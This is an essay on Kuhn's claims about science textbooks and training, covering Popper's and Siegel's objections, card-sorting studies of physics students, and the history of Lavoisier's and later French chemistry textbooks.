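The best-known criticism came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. In "Normal Science and its Dangers", in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he admitted that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it before reading Kuhn. But he denied that it was normal, since he thought few of the scientists whom historians remember had worked that way. Even a descriptive botanist, he argued, meets real problems about how plants spread or resist disease. He accepted that the pattern of a single ruling theory followed by a revolution fits astronomy fairly well, but he said it does not fit the theory of matter, where at least three theories had competed since antiquity and the discussion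 between their supporters had been fruitful.

Kuhn answered this last point in his 1969 postscript. He wrote that until about 1920 theories of matter had mostly been tools used by many groups of specialists, not the subject that any one group studied. Different groups could choose different tools without disagreeing about their own field. The answer is reasonable, but it makes his description depend heavily on where a historian draws the boundaries of a community, because agreement is easier to find almost anywhere if the communities are small enough.

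### Objections to dogmatic training

Popper also thought that normal science was dangerous. He said one ought to feel sorry for the normal scientist, who "has been taught badly" and is "a victim of indoctrination". In his view, such a person has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it, especially in quantum mechanics, and is really an applied scientist. He remembered the physicist Philipp Frank complaining in about 1933 that most of his engineering students just wanted facts and were uneasy with unsettled theories. Popper believed that all university teaching should encourage critical thinking, and he saw a danger to science and even to civilization if the attitude of Frank's students became normal.

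Popper and Kuhn were closer than this suggests. Popper wrote that he had always seen a need for some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Kuhn defended resistance to anomalies partly for a very similar reason. They disagreed about how much dogmatism was useful and how long it should last. Popper wanted a scientist to defend a theory stubbornly while others attacked it, whereas Kuhn thought that most members of a mature field should leave its foundations alone most of the time.

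In the paper that opens the volume, Kuhn had replied to Popper, who traced science back to the critical discussions of the early Greek philosophers. Kuhn argued that a field marks its transition to a science by giving up critical discussion. Philosophers, he thought, had gone on debating fundamentals ever since, while astronomers had been able to stop. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that more criticism is always better, but it does not show that students have to learn without criticism. A chess player, for example, can know why the rules are as they are, and who once wanted to change them, and still play by them.

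In his reply to the critics at the end of the volume, Kuhn said that his remarks were both descriptions and recommendations. He argued that scientists' behavior has essential functions, so they should go on behaving much as they do unless there is another way to achieve the same results. His recommendation depended on that condition, but he had not compared textbook training with an alternative. Popper, for his part, offered no evidence that students who had learned to criticize made better physicists.

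Stephen Brush, a physicist turned historian at the University of Maryland, published "Should the History of Science Be Rated X?" in the journal *Science* in March 1974. Historians had begun to describe scientists who kept theories despite contrary experiments or chose them partly for their beauty, whereas scientists liked to think of themselves as open-minded people who follow the evidence wherever it leads. Brush asked whether young students should be protected from the historians' accounts, as children are from X-rated films.

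Brush's advice depended on what the teacher wanted. Teachers who wished to present the scientist as a neutral finder of facts should avoid the new history, while those who wanted to counteract the dogmatism of textbooks might find it useful. Brush and Kuhn gave different reasons for keeping history out of training. Kuhn thought students had little to gain from the details of discarded theories, whereas the danger that Brush discussed was that students would learn how scientists behave and either copy them or lose respect for them. Neither man tested these claims about students.

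Harvey Siegel, an American philosopher of education, objected on moral grounds. In 1978 he compared Kuhn's view of textbooks with that of Joseph Schwab, a Chicago educator who wanted students to learn science as a process of inquiry rather than a set of finished conclusions. Siegel preferred Schwab's view. In a 1979 article he criticized both Kuhn and Brush for allowing teachers to distort the history of science. He thought that indoctrination depends on how students hold a belief, so they can be indoctrinated with something true if they learn to hold it without regard to the evidence. In his view, teachers owe students reasons, even if the students would become productive researchers without them.

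Kuhn's defense of textbooks cannot answer this, because he defended them by their results. The problems students solve are a biased sample of the evidence, because authors choose problems that the theory solves, just as they choose the tables of measurements. This weakens a supporter's possible reply that each solved problem gives students a reason to accept the theory. Siegel's objection is weaker against the exercises themselves, since an author could keep them all and add an honest chapter on the theory's rivals and failures. Kuhn gave no evidence that students who read such a chapter would become worse scientists.

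## Tests on physics students and modern textbooks (1979 to the present)

Around 1980, psychologists began to test how physics students see resemblances between problems, a subject on which Kuhn had offered only informal evidence. Meanwhile, physicists and science educators were checking the history in their textbooks, often with Kuhn's complaints in mind.

### How experts and beginners sort problems

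The best-known experiment tests something very close to Kuhn's similarity relation. For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser typed 24 mechanics problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics* on cards. They asked eight advanced doctoral students ("experts") and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics ("novices") to sort the cards by how the problems would be solved. The students could not use pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

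Novices and experts both sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped them differently. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven of them paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked unlike each other but could both be solved by conservation of energy. Experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for novices.

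For a second test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the physical principles varied separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted entirely by appearance, and put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although both depended on momentum. A fourth-year physics major sorted partly by principle, but split the force problems into piles by object. This looks like the gradual learning Kuhn described, although the researchers illustrated each level of skill with only one person's piles.

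They also asked two physicists and two undergraduates, both with A grades in mechanics, how they would approach these problems. In one, a block drops onto a spring, and the solver has to find the spring's maximum compression. A physicist equated the energy the block loses in falling with the energy stored in the spring. An undergraduate remembered formulas for the block's weight and the spring's force, and set them equal. Suppose a one-kilogram block falls half a meter onto a spring with a stiffness of 980 newtons per meter. The undergraduate's method gives a compression of 1 centimeter, which is where the block would eventually come to rest. The physicist's gives about 11. The undergraduate had two correct formulas and could do the algebra, but he had likened the problem to the wrong kind. Kuhn had said that students have difficulty at just this step, setting up the equations.

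Other results fit Kuhn's account less well. He had declined to specify how two problems are alike, but the physicists could. They mentioned features that the problems did not state outright, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of external forces. When Chi and colleagues asked people to talk about inclined planes, the experts named the relevant laws and the conditions for using them, and the researchers could rewrite their answers as if-then rules. Kuhn could reply that physicists learn to state the rules after they learn to see the resemblance, and the experiment can't show which comes first.

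### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The most informative comparison comes from Mason and Singh's *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016). They wanted to repeat the experiment with whole classes instead of eight volunteers, but they could identify only seven of the original problems because Chi's group had discarded the rest. They gave 25 problems to 403 introductory physics students. One class of 109 in an algebra-based course got a set that included the seven original problems, while 180 students in a calculus-based course got a set without them. The table shows the percentage of each group who made each kind of pile.

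| Pile | Chi's 8 novices | Chi's 8 experts | 109 algebra students, on Chi's 7 problems | 180 calculus students, on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50 | 0 | 19 | 18 |
| Pulleys | 37.5 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| Newton's second law | 0 | 75 | 18 | 38 |
| Energy principles | 0 | 75 | 31 | 73 |
| Momentum principles | 25 | 75 | 11 | 64 |

Many beginners evidently used the experts' categories. Mason and Singh suggested that Chi's novices might have forgotten their physics, but Chi and colleagues say they had just completed the course. The studies used different problems, which probably explains part of the gap between their results, and the small number of volunteers may also have contributed.

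The table also makes the beginners look better than they were, because a student can make a pile called "energy" and put the wrong problems in it. A fuller account, *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016), counted a problem as well placed only if its pile reflected the physics needed to solve it. By that standard the calculus students placed 34 percent of the problems well on average, and an algebra class given the same set placed 19 percent well. Mason and Singh also tested 21 graduate students, whose results overlapped heavily with those of the calculus students, and seven professors, who did much better than the graduate students. If Chi's doctoral students were like these graduate students, her "experts" were only partway to expertise, and physicists go on learning to recognize resemblances after they have finished most of their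 textbooks.

*An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes an earlier card-sorting study by Veldhuis, who tested 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from a set of problems modeled on Chi's or from a similar set of ordinary textbook exercises. When he used sets in which each problem combined one object with one principle, the professors sorted by principle, while the beginners' sorting was more complicated than Chi had found. The difference between professors and beginners therefore seems to appear most clearly when the researcher designs the problems to bring it out.

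Wolf and colleagues asked 18 professors and 23 students to sort 50 problems. Most of the variation was between people who made a few large piles, whom the researchers called stackers, and people who made many small ones, whom they called spreaders. Whether someone was a professor or a student explained less of it. The researchers also reported, from an informal survey of colleagues, that attempts to repeat Chi's experiment fail more often than not and that the failures go unpublished. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), which adapts the task to test an AI model, calls the design "notoriously difficult to replicate".

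Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre provide firmer support with a different method in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*. They asked experts and novices to judge whether mechanics problems would be solved similarly. Experts relied mainly on the underlying principles and novices mainly on surface features, but experts also did worse when surface similarities were misleading.

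The agreement Kuhn expected among trained people also has limits. Wolf and colleagues report a study by Lin and Singh in which 22 undergraduate physics majors and six faculty members sorted quantum mechanics problems. Three professors who graded the results sometimes preferred someone else's grouping to their own, and two disliked calling any grouping good or poor. Specialists largely agree about elementary mechanics, but this result suggests that they agree less even on topics well short of current research.

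Together, these studies moderately support the idea of a learned similarity relation. They don't show that solving textbook problems produces it, because they all compare people at different stages. A professor has solved more problems than a sophomore, but has also taught the subject, done research in it, and passed several rounds of selection.

### Learning from solutions and learning from practice

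To find out what causes the improvement, researchers have to assign students to different kinds of training. John Sweller and Graham Cooper did this for school algebra in 1985, in five experiments. In the first, they found that university mathematics students and older school pupils were better than younger pupils at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. For example, to isolate *a*, a student would normally divide first in c(a + b) = f but subtract first in ca + b = f.

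In the other experiments, some students alternated between studying worked examples (problems with their full solutions written out) and solving similar problems. The rest solved all the problems themselves. The students with worked examples spent less time learning and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Sweller explained this by the limits of working memory. Beginners faced with an unfamiliar problem use most of their attention searching for a way to the answer and have little left for noticing what kind of problem it is.

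Studying the examples helped students only on test problems with the same structure. This suggests that people learn particular cases before general rules, as Kuhn thought. But a researcher also needs to extend a solution to a problem that does not match it, as Bernoulli did with the pendulum and the water jet, and the examples did not help students do this.

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 effect estimates from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. On average, worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 68th percentile. The gain was similar whether students used the examples while first learning a skill or while practicing it. Examples of correct solutions worked better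 alone than combined with incorrect ones.

They also found that examples helped less when students were prompted to explain the solutions to themselves. The prompts may have taken up time or attention, though a supporter of Kuhn might take the result as evidence that students can learn from a solution without putting its principle into words. The analysis covers mathematics, where students usually carry out a procedure. Other researchers have found that worked examples lose their advantage as students gain experience.

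These experiments separate studying solved problems from working on unsolved ones, which Kuhn treated together. A textbook chapter usually gives a few solved problems and then many unsolved ones, and Kuhn gave the unsolved ones most of the credit for learning. For beginners, though, studying solutions seems to teach more per hour than practice alone.

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, raised a more serious doubt about the value of practice. The Korean physics students they studied estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics but still had many well-known misunderstandings of basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

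The students estimated these numbers themselves, and all of them had solved at least 300 problems, so the study can't show what the first few dozen contributed. But it shows that students can keep solving problems successfully long after the problems have stopped improving their understanding. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, found a similar gap with electric circuits. His students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on a conventional problem that required them to set up and solve equations, but only 4.9 on a question that tested the same ideas with almost no calculation and that physics teachers consider easier.

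These results count against Kuhn's view that students learn what a science's terms mean by using them in problems. One could reply that these students have learned enough for normal science, since they can solve the puzzles their field sets. This reply keeps the claim that problems train researchers but gives up much of the claim that problems teach students about nature. It also assumes that someone who misunderstands force can solve unfamiliar problems, which neither study tested.

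### Planck and the ultraviolet catastrophe

The evidence on the invisibility claim comes from textbooks rather than their readers. In 1979 the physicist Andrew Whitaker published two articles in the journal *Physics Education* on what he called quasi-history. He meant the stories that authors tell to enliven a physics lesson, rearranging the past to follow the logical steps of the physics. His best-known example is Max Planck's discovery of the quantum.

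The usual story is about the light that a hot, perfectly black body gives off at each frequency. Lord Rayleigh and James Jeans used classical physics to predict that the energy would increase without limit toward the ultraviolet, which is absurd. To avoid this "ultraviolet catastrophe", Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in small packets, or quanta.

The events happened in a different order. Physicists were using a law that Wilhelm Wien had proposed in 1896, which gives sensible results in the ultraviolet. Planck was trying to explain why heat flows only from hot bodies to cold ones, and in 1899 he thought he had derived Wien's law from fundamental principles. In the autumn of 1900, new measurements in Berlin showed that the law failed in the infrared. Planck announced a corrected formula in October, and in December he derived it using energy elements of size hν, where ν is the frequency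 and h a new constant. Rayleigh had published a short note in June 1900, but it played little part in Planck's reasoning. Rayleigh and Jeans worked out the full classical law in 1905, and Paul Ehrenfest introduced the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911.

For an oscillator of frequency ν at temperature T, the classical theory gives an average energy of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Wien's law amounts to hν e^(−hν/kT), and Planck's to hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1). The table shows where the first two fail by giving each as a share of Planck's value, which agrees with experiment.

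| Frequency | Wien's law | Classical law |
|---|---|---|
| Low (hν = 0.1 kT) | 10% | 105% |
| Middle (hν = kT) | 63% | 172% |
| High (hν = 10 kT) | almost exactly 100% | about 2,200 times too large |

Planck was correcting the left-hand column at low frequencies, but in the textbook story he corrects the right-hand column at high frequencies. In his own history of the subject, *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn argued that in 1900 Planck did not mean that an oscillator's energy can take only certain values, and that Einstein and Ehrenfest were the first to recognize this restriction, around 1906. Other historians think Planck came closer to the idea than Kuhn allowed.

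The example supports half of Kuhn's claim about textbooks. The story leaves out the question Planck was asking, as Kuhn said textbook authors do, but it doesn't hide the revolution. It describes a theory that failed spectacularly and a bold new idea that replaced it, which is closer to Kuhn's own pattern of crisis and revolution than the real events were. Physics textbooks commonly describe a break between classical and modern physics, but they leave out how gradual and confusing it was for the people who made it.

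### Ratings of chemistry and physics textbooks

Mansoor Niaz, a chemistry educator in Venezuela, studied larger numbers of textbooks. He reconstructed an episode from the work of historians, made a short list of points a good account should cover, and judged whether each textbook explained a point satisfactorily, only mentioned it or left it out. In 1998 he applied this method to the chapters on the atom in 23 general chemistry textbooks, from J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays to Bohr's model. The books gave the experimental results but rarely explained the rival interpretations the experiments were meant to decide between. In a later study he found that chemistry textbooks describe Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge with little or no mention of Felix Ehrenhaft, the Viennese physicist who disputed it for years.

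In 2010 Niaz, Stephen Klassen and two colleagues examined how 103 university physics textbooks present the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by supposing that light consists of quanta, an idea most physicists rejected for well over a decade. Millikan had confirmed Einstein's equation by 1916 but still called the idea behind it reckless. In his 1950 autobiography, he presented the experiment as proof of light quanta. Few of the textbooks mentioned the resistance to the idea or Millikan's part in it, so a student would conclude that Einstein proposed quanta and Millikan proved them. This supports Kuhn's claim that textbooks make scientific revolutions invisible. Millikan's autobiography is also an even better example of a scientist rewriting his own past than Dalton's recollections are.

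Fouad Abd-El-Khalick, Mindy Waters and An-Phong Le (2008) asked whether textbooks had improved. They examined 14 American high school chemistry textbooks, including successive editions of popular titles spanning up to four decades. They scored each book from −3 to +3 on how clearly and consistently it presented ideas about science, for example that theories can change, that scientists' expectations affect what they observe, and that no single "scientific method" exists. The books scored poorly, and with few exceptions the scores stayed level or fell over time. A larger team led by Abd-El-Khalick examined biology and physics textbooks in 2017, and the results were also discouraging.

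This is useful evidence about teaching, but only indirect evidence about revolutions. A textbook could score well by explaining clearly that theories change, without describing the phlogiston theory or any other theory that changed.

The scoring also depends on the analyst's view of science. Matthews reports that educators ignored the first edition of *Structure* and took Kuhn up enthusiastically after the second edition appeared in 1970. A 1969 anthology of sixty papers on science teaching never mentioned him. Matthews thinks educators embraced Kuhn more than they appraised him. Kuhn had done much to popularize some of the ideas on the 2008 list, especially the idea that theories affect observation. Textbooks that fail such a test differ from a view of science that Kuhn helped to shape, so counting every failure as confirmation that he was right would be circular. Niaz's method is less prone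 to this problem because he checked the books against particular events that historians have documented.

These content studies show that recent textbooks leave out most of the controversy, but none of them tested readers, so we don't know how much the omission changes what students believe. A physics student may skip the historical boxes or hear a better account from a teacher.

### Why the tests say little about older textbooks

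Halliday and Resnick's textbook has long sets of numbered problems at the end of each chapter, and the students in Chi's sorting experiments had taken a semester course built around such problems. Kuhn's claim about training fits this kind of course well, but he also applied it to earlier textbooks and to classics like the *Principia*, whose readers learned by following proofs, watching demonstrations or repeating experiments. Experiments on modern sophomores can't show what readers of Lavoisier gained from his book.

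Wolf and colleagues suggest that beginners in Mason and Singh's classes used fewer superficial categories than Chi's novices partly because physics teachers had changed their courses in response to Chi's findings. If teaching can change the result within about thirty years, it is risky to assume that either result holds for students at a German university in 1910.

The ratings of content are even harder to apply to older textbooks. Niaz could mark a book down for omitting the resistance to light quanta because historians now know how the dispute ended. An author writing about radiation in 1912 had to decide what to tell students about a question his colleagues had not settled, so he had no finished revolution to hide. For such books, the useful evidence is in prefaces, successive editions, letters, lecture notes and examination papers, which show what the author knew at the time and what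 he chose to teach.

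## Lavoisier's textbook and the chemical revolution

Chemists left plenty of this kind of evidence, because some of them were writing books for students by 1600. The historian Owen Hannaway argued in *The Chemists and the Word* (1975) that chemistry first became a discipline through such books. Lavoisier wrote one for beginners almost two centuries after the earliest of them, while chemists were still arguing about phlogiston.

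### Libavius and the first teachable chemistry

In the sixteenth century, chemistry was mostly a disordered collection of recipes, which masters often passed to their disciples as secrets. In his *Alchemia* (1597), the German schoolmaster and physician Andreas Libavius tried to organize the recipes by starting with definitions and sorting the procedures under them. As García-Belmar, Bertomeu-Sánchez and Bensaude-Vincent (2005) explain in *The Power of Didactic Writings*, Hannaway thought that chemistry separated from alchemy less by giving up beliefs, such as the transmutation of metals, than by changing how chemists set out their subject. In his view, chemistry became a public body of knowledge that a teacher could present in a rational order.

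Hannaway contrasted Libavius with Oswald Croll, a follower of the physician Paracelsus, whose *Basilica chymica* appeared in 1609. They disagreed over what words can reveal about nature, and Libavius attacked Croll in 1615. The *Medical History* review of Hannaway also credits the French logician Petrus Ramus, whose method of arranging a subject let scholars build disciplines out of practical knowledge.

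Hannaway also claimed that a textbook's arrangement can start new research. Once an author has classified a set of substances, anything that fits badly becomes a problem, which readers may try to solve with a better hypothesis or an experiment. Kuhn, by contrast, thought textbook writers received their problems from researchers. Hannaway's account also implies that chemistry was a discipline before it had a paradigm, since Kuhn thought it had no shared model until the time of Boyle and Boerhaave.

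The main criticism of Hannaway is that he made Libavius too modern and relied too heavily on one book. Bruce Moran's 2007 study draws on many of Libavius's other writings. Young (2008), reviewing it, points out that Libavius firmly defended the transmutation of metals, so he was not separating chemistry from alchemy in our sense. In Moran's account, according to Shackelford (2009), Libavius made room for an academic chemistry largely by attacking others, including Paracelsians who claimed revealed knowledge and professors who dismissed laboratory work as a lower-class craft. Libavius's contemporaries criticized him for having little laboratory experience himself. The historian Stephen Clucas thinks his reform had limited success because he built it on Aristotle's philosophy, which was losing support (summarized in Shackelford 2011).

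These criticisms weaken Hannaway's contrast between an orderly teacher and an obscure mystic. They do less harm to his idea that classifying things for students creates problems for researchers, but Libavius alone is weak evidence for it.

### How a list of names became a book for beginners

Lavoisier published his *Traité élémentaire de chimie* in 1789, and Robert Kerr translated it into English the next year. Lavoisier explained in the preface that he had only meant to expand a paper on chemical names that he read to the Academy of Sciences in April 1787. That year he, Guyton de Morveau, Berthollet and Antoine de Fourcroy proposed a new set of names. Lavoisier followed the philosopher Condillac, who held that reasoning depends on a well-made language. He concluded that nobody could improve the language of a science without improving the science, and the paper gradually turned into a treatise.

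Before the new system of names, chemists used terms such as "oil of vitriol" and "butter of antimony" for substances that were neither oils nor butters, and were often poisonous. The new system named substances for what they were made of. All acids were supposed to contain oxygen, so each acid was named for the substance combined with it. Sulphuric and sulphurous acid both contained sulphur, and the ending showed which had more oxygen. A metal that had taken up oxygen became an "oxyd". A believer in phlogiston thought that the powder left by roasting a metal was simpler than the metal, so he could hardly use this word without giving up his theory. Students who learned the new vocabulary therefore also learned Lavoisier's side of the dispute.

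Lavoisier made it a rule to move only from the known to the unknown and to draw only conclusions that followed directly from experiment. He complained that other authors began with the elements of matter and tables of affinities, the supposed strengths of attraction between substances, and so used undefined terms and assumed that beginners already knew the science. He thought a first course could do little more than make the language and apparatus familiar, and that it took three or four years of constant work to become a chemist.

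Lavoisier did not follow this rule perfectly. His opening chapter is about caloric, a fluid of heat that nobody had isolated, though he allowed that readers could treat it simply as whatever pushes particles apart. His order of presentation was also less new than he claimed. García-Belmar and colleagues point out that Pierre-Joseph Macquer had already combined "simple to complex" with "known to unknown" in 1753, and that Antoine Baumé defended "simple to complex" in 1773.

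Lavoisier also explained what he had left out:

- He omitted affinities, which he thought might one day become the most systematic part of chemistry, because the main data were missing. He admitted that vanity might have influenced him, since Guyton de Morveau was writing an article on the subject.
- He included no chapter on the ultimate elements of matter, a question he considered metaphysical. He used "element" for the last point that chemical analysis could reach, and thought that any element might later turn out to be a compound.
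- He gave no history of the subject or of other chemists' opinions, because it would tire beginners and distract them.

Kuhn later gave much the same reason for the missing history in textbooks. But Lavoisier left out the dispute while he was still a party to it, which supports Kuhn's claim that textbooks make revolutions invisible and counts against the idea that textbooks appear only after a revolution is over. He didn't hide the dispute completely. The preface criticizes the four elements of the Greeks and names Georg Stahl, the main author of the phlogiston theory, among the chemists who made assertions without proof. Beginners had no phlogiston theory to unlearn, and Lavoisier ended the preface by quoting Condillac's remark that people who have never studied a subject will understand a clear book better than those who have studied it a great deal.

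The list of simple substances in the second part of Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* applies his definition of an element. It has 33 entries, including 17 metals, which phlogiston chemists had considered compounds. Water and air, two of the old elements, are missing because chemists had separated them into parts. The list gives the old names beside the new ones, so a reader could learn that oxygen had been called "dephlogisticated air".

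The list also left later chemists with problems to solve. Lavoisier included the "radical" of muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, although nobody had isolated it. He was sure the acid contained oxygen, so he assumed it contained something else for the oxygen to combine with. He also listed lime and four other earths, but he suspected that they were metals combined with oxygen. Humphry Davy, an English chemist, obtained the metal from lime in 1808, and two years later he argued that muriatic acid contains no oxygen. Lavoisier had reasoned the same way in both cases, but he was wrong about the acid.

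### Twelve days of heated mercury

The third chapter introduces students to the composition of air through an experiment. Lavoisier put four ounces of mercury in a glass flask with a long, bent neck that opened under a bell jar standing in more mercury. The flask and jar together held about 50 French cubic inches of air, or about a liter. He kept the mercury in the flask close to boiling for twelve days. On the second day, red specks appeared on its surface. They increased for several days and then stopped increasing.

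When the apparatus had cooled, between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained. A candle went out in it at once, and animals suffocated within seconds. Lavoisier collected 45 grains of the red powder, a little over two grams, and heated it more strongly in a small retort. It turned back into 41½ grains of liquid mercury and gave off 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned dazzlingly. Priestley had obtained his gas from the same kind of powder.

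Lavoisier's measurements agree with one another. The air lost 7 or 8 cubic inches, and the powder released 7 or 8 as it turned back into mercury, losing 3½ grains. By his figures a cubic inch of oxygen weighed about half a grain, so 3½ grains should fill roughly 7 cubic inches. When he mixed the two gases again, he got something very like ordinary air. A phlogiston chemist could explain why the air went bad by saying that the mercury had released phlogiston into it, but it was much harder to explain why the metal gained the weight that the air had lost.

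Lavoisier warned readers that the experiment did not give the exact composition of air, because mercury cannot take up all the oxygen. In this experiment it took up about 15 percent of the air's volume. He put the actual share of oxygen in air at 27 percent, and the modern figure is 21 percent.

He then made the experiment a pattern for others. The next chapter names the two gases, and the one after that replaces the mercury with sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal. Metals come later. Each time, students could look for the same results, in which some gas disappears, the burning body gains its weight, and heat is released. When Lavoisier burned 45 grains of phosphorus, it took up about 69 grains of oxygen, so a student could work out that the product should weigh 114 grains. This is close to Kuhn's idea of an exemplar, although Lavoisier set no exercises. Because sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal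 all followed this pattern and formed acids when they burned, Lavoisier wrongly taught that oxygen was what made any substance acidic.

The account is tidier than the laboratory work behind it. Lavoisier told readers that he had to repeat the experiment several times, since it was hard to save all the air and powder in one attempt, and that he would often describe two or three experiments as one. He also wrote that he, Priestley and the Swedish chemist Carl Scheele had discovered the gas at almost the same time, but he didn't mention that Priestley had told him about it over dinner in Paris in 1774.

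### Lavoisier, Fourcroy and Chaptal

Two of Lavoisier's allies, the popular lecturer Fourcroy and Jean-Antoine Chaptal, also wrote chemistry textbooks. Chaptal taught in Montpellier and later became a minister under Napoleon. Bensaude-Vincent (1990) compared the three men's books in *A view of the chemical revolution through contemporary textbooks*, and her notes on the editions show how they fared.

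| Author | First edition | Later French editions | English editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavoisier | 1789 | 1793, which he disowned as a counterfeit | Five in Edinburgh, 1790–1802 |
| Fourcroy | 1782, in two volumes | Four more by 1794, by then in five volumes | 1785 and 1798 |
| Chaptal | 1790, in three volumes | 1794, 1796 and 1803 | London, 1791, 1795 and 1800, and several in America |

Fourcroy's book began as lessons on both natural history and chemistry. In 1782 he explained the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's alternative without committing himself to either, then adopted Lavoisier's over the next few years, between editions of the same textbook. In 1792 he condensed the subject into twelve headings that started, like Lavoisier's, with light, heat and combustion but went on to plant and animal matter. Chaptal wanted chemistry to be closely tied to medicine and mineralogy, and later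 wrote four volumes on its uses in industry. Lavoisier, Fourcroy and Chaptal all claimed to proceed from the simple to the complex, but García-Belmar and colleagues note that their books were very different.

Bensaude-Vincent argued that historians who apply Kuhn's terms too mechanically overlook what happens inside normal science, and that textbooks are a good place to see a science becoming normal. Her argument revises Kuhn's account more than it refutes it. The three textbook authors came to share a theory and a vocabulary, which is enough for a paradigm. But they disagreed about what belonged in chemistry, a bigger difference than those in level and teaching method that Kuhn expected between rival textbooks.

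Lavoisier considered his book unfinished. Bensaude-Vincent found that he called it "un ouvrage imparfait" (an imperfect work) in a private memorandum, and in December 1792 he drafted two outlines for a new course. He was guillotined in 1794 before he could write it.

### French textbooks after Lavoisier

Bensaude-Vincent later studied the lesser-known French authors with García-Belmar and Bertomeu-Sánchez. Their 2003 book covers the years 1789 to 1852. *A Genre of Scientific Literature* (2004) describes their list of 483 chemistry textbooks published between 1789 and 1865. They included only works whose authors or publishers stated that the books were for teaching. This avoided the problem with the quantum books, some of which counted as textbooks only because teachers used them.

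Every textbook author had to decide how to arrange a growing number of substances. Louis-Jacques Thenard, whose treatise was the official model for French textbooks in the first third of the nineteenth century, sorted the metals into six groups by how strongly they attract oxygen. He also followed Lavoisier in treating acids as compounds of oxygen. His scheme became harder to defend as chemists learned more about acids that contain hydrogen but no oxygen, and about ammonia, an alkali that is not a metal oxide.

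In 1816 the physicist André-Marie Ampère proposed a "natural" classification, which grouped elements by all their properties rather than by a single one, as botanists did with plants. Chemists mostly ignored it until a new generation of textbook writers took it up in the 1830s and 1840s. Jean-Baptiste Dumas grouped the non-metals by how many atoms of each combined with hydrogen, which put chlorine together with similar elements. Others preferred Thenard's groups because students could learn them easily. In 1845 Ferdinand Hoefer published a small book that presented eight classifications. Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues report that this debate took place in the forewords and chapters of textbooks, not in journals, though Ampère's essay had appeared in one.

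This is better evidence for Hannaway's idea than Libavius is, because arranging chapters led these authors to ask which elements were really alike. It also shows how such questioning can stop. In 1852 an official syllabus, partly written by Dumas, prescribed natural families for non-metals and Thenard's groups for metals. Its authors called this a temporary compromise, but it lasted until the end of the century.

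Chemists disagreed more deeply about atoms. They could measure that 8 parts of oxygen by weight combine with 1 part of hydrogen to form water. They called 8 the equivalent weight of oxygen, and they could use it without any theory of matter. To find the weight of an oxygen atom, they also had to know how many atoms of each kind water contains. If there are two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom. Thenard wrote in 1827 that substances undoubtedly combined atom by atom, but that nobody could say how many atoms took part.

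In 1836 Dumas said in a lecture that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. García-Belmar and colleagues found that French textbook writers responded in different ways, whereas historians had usually supposed that they obediently switched to equivalents. In 1843 the seventh edition of Mateu Orfila's textbook dropped the chapter on atomic theory and cut the introduction from 35 pages to six, but Orfila still explained reactions by attractions between particles. Jean Jacques Colin, who taught at a military school, replaced "atom" with "molecule" so that he would not have to write about half an atom. Other authors went on using atomic theory throughout the 1840s. Few of them doubted that matter consists of particles, and the open question was how to count the particles.

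After 1860 most European chemists adopted atomic weights, but Marcellin Berthelot, who opposed them, dominated French chemistry. Followers of the atomist Adolphe Wurtz had to publish their research in the language of equivalents, so they put their own views in textbooks. Alfred Naquet's textbook sold out in a year and a half and was translated into English, German and Russian. Fleck had described claims becoming more certain as they moved from journals to textbooks, but here the journals kept to the orthodox view while the textbooks promoted atomic weights.

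García-Belmar and colleagues conclude that textbooks were creative, but they define creativity broadly, as any original interpretation that an author expresses in writing or teaching, whether or not other chemists accept it. By that definition, almost any author who has to choose how to arrange the material is creative. They concede that nineteenth-century textbooks rarely reported substantial new experiments. Their evidence is stronger against Kuhn's claim that competing textbooks agree than it is for the claim that textbook writers changed chemistry.

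### Italy, Spain and Portugal

Holmes (1995) quotes I. Bernard Cohen's view that Lavoisier's chemical revolution passes every test for a scientific revolution, and that people saw it as one at the time. In her introduction to a 2006 collection, however, Bensaude-Vincent reported on three case studies of Italian, Spanish and Portuguese textbooks, which suggest that only a minority of chemists in those countries saw Lavoisier's chemistry as a change of paradigm. Many others described it as a change that left much of the subject as it was. She added that this agreed with recent scholarship, which found more continuity in eighteenth-century chemistry than Kuhn did.

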